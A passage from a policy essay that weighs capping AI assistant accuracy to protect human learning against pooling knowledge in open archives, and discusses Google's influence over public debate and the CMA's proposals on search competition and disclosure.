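The cap would also cause more wrong decisions at first, and the model can be used to estimate how many. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, AI advice initially raised people's success rate to 91%, but the rate fell back to 65% as general knowledge declined. If a cap held the precision of their personal knowledge to 2 instead of 4, the initial rate would be 80% (95% × 84%), so eleven more decisions in every hundred would go wrong at the start.

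In return, the cap might prevent the later decline and eventually leave people 15 points better off. But people would do worse with the cap until general knowledge would have lost half its precision without it. The comparison also favors the cap by assuming that it stops the decline completely.

The people harmed by the cap may not be the ones who benefit from it. Someone choosing investments might accept slightly worse advice to benefit the next generation. But a patient whose illness the system could have identified may die before seeing any benefit, and comparing averages gives that loss no special weight.

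How a developer lowers accuracy matters too. If it made the system state things it had good reason to think false, the answers would be dishonest. Refusals and vaguer answers can be honest, and the accuracy standard of Evans and colleagues almost always permits silence. But even an honest refusal could endanger someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together.

Nobody could set the right cap today, because it depends on the elasticity of effort, which researchers haven't measured. A cap strict enough for casual programmers might do needless harm in surgery, and people could get around a national cap by using a system from abroad.

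Milder measures could protect learning without withholding answers from people who urgently need them. Denton and colleagues cite early evidence that generative AI can help people develop over time if designers build in the right support, but they also cite studies in which unsupported use harmed learning. For example, a school could have its assistant ask for a pupil's own attempt before it replies. Professions could keep requiring training in the skills their members need when the assistant is wrong or unavailable.

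### Pooling what people learn

The learning model also supports better pooling of human knowledge through public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search. This doesn't require worse AI answers, and according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, it "unambiguously makes people better off".

A cap on AI advice makes it less useful, so people put more effort into learning. Better pooling of what people learn lets the same effort teach more people, and it also encourages effort by adding to general knowledge. If a forum loses a quarter of its posts, as Stack Overflow did, the remaining posts have to be a third more useful to others, on average, to make up the loss (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33).

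AI companies could have their assistants help someone fix an unusual bug, then offer to publish the problem and its solution in an open archive, with private details removed. The programmer would get the same quick answer, and the next person with that bug could find the solution without asking the same company. People would need to check the archive's contents, and it would be worth testing whether busy users accept the offer.

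Pooling might not be enough. In the model, large communities can tolerate advice that is twice as precise only if pooling improves enormously, and an archive cannot pool information about a council meeting that nobody attended. But while the size of the danger is unknown, pooling is a much safer policy than capping accuracy. If the model turns out to be wrong, a country that spent money on better archives will still have them, whereas a cap would have withheld correct answers for no benefit.

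### Power over public debate

A company that trained its assistant to keep public debate varied would have to decide what a healthy debate looks like. Google, which handles more than 90% of British searches, would be making that decision for most of the country. Denton and colleagues accept that their proposal raises questions of paternalism, and want developers to state whose welfare they promote, over what period and according to which values. This would help critics but give them no say in the training objective, whereas voters can remove a government whose idea of the public good they dislike.

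However, companies have this influence whether or not they try to manage it. Google already chooses where an Overview appears and which links it contains. In May 2026 it announced changes to its search box that bring AI Overviews and AI Mode together (Foo). These choices affect what millions of people read, even if Google makes them only for convenience. The objection about power is therefore much stronger against vague or hidden aims, such as making debate healthier, than against a visible link, which readers can ignore.

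Outsiders can also measure how varied AI answers are. When publishers wanted to know how valuable their visits from AI search were, the CMA took a similar approach. It expects Google to label those visits so that publishers can judge them by their own standards, and it chose not to rely on Google's measure of quality. AI companies could likewise give independent researchers large, anonymised samples of their answers to common questions. The researchers could measure how much the answers overlap and argue in public about whether the overlap is harmful, without the company having to define a good debate.

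Such disclosure would probably have to cover the whole industry to be useful. The CMA dropped a proposal for Google to publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers, partly because nobody could have compared them with rivals' figures.

Competition could reduce one company's power more directly. In September 2026 the CMA proposed that Android phones and the Chrome browser should offer people a choice of search services, including AI assistants that meet certain criteria. But Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that competing companies have less reason than a monopolist to sustain their sources. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring every service on the choice screen to credit publishers and let users reach the original pages. The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA expected to decide by the end of the year.
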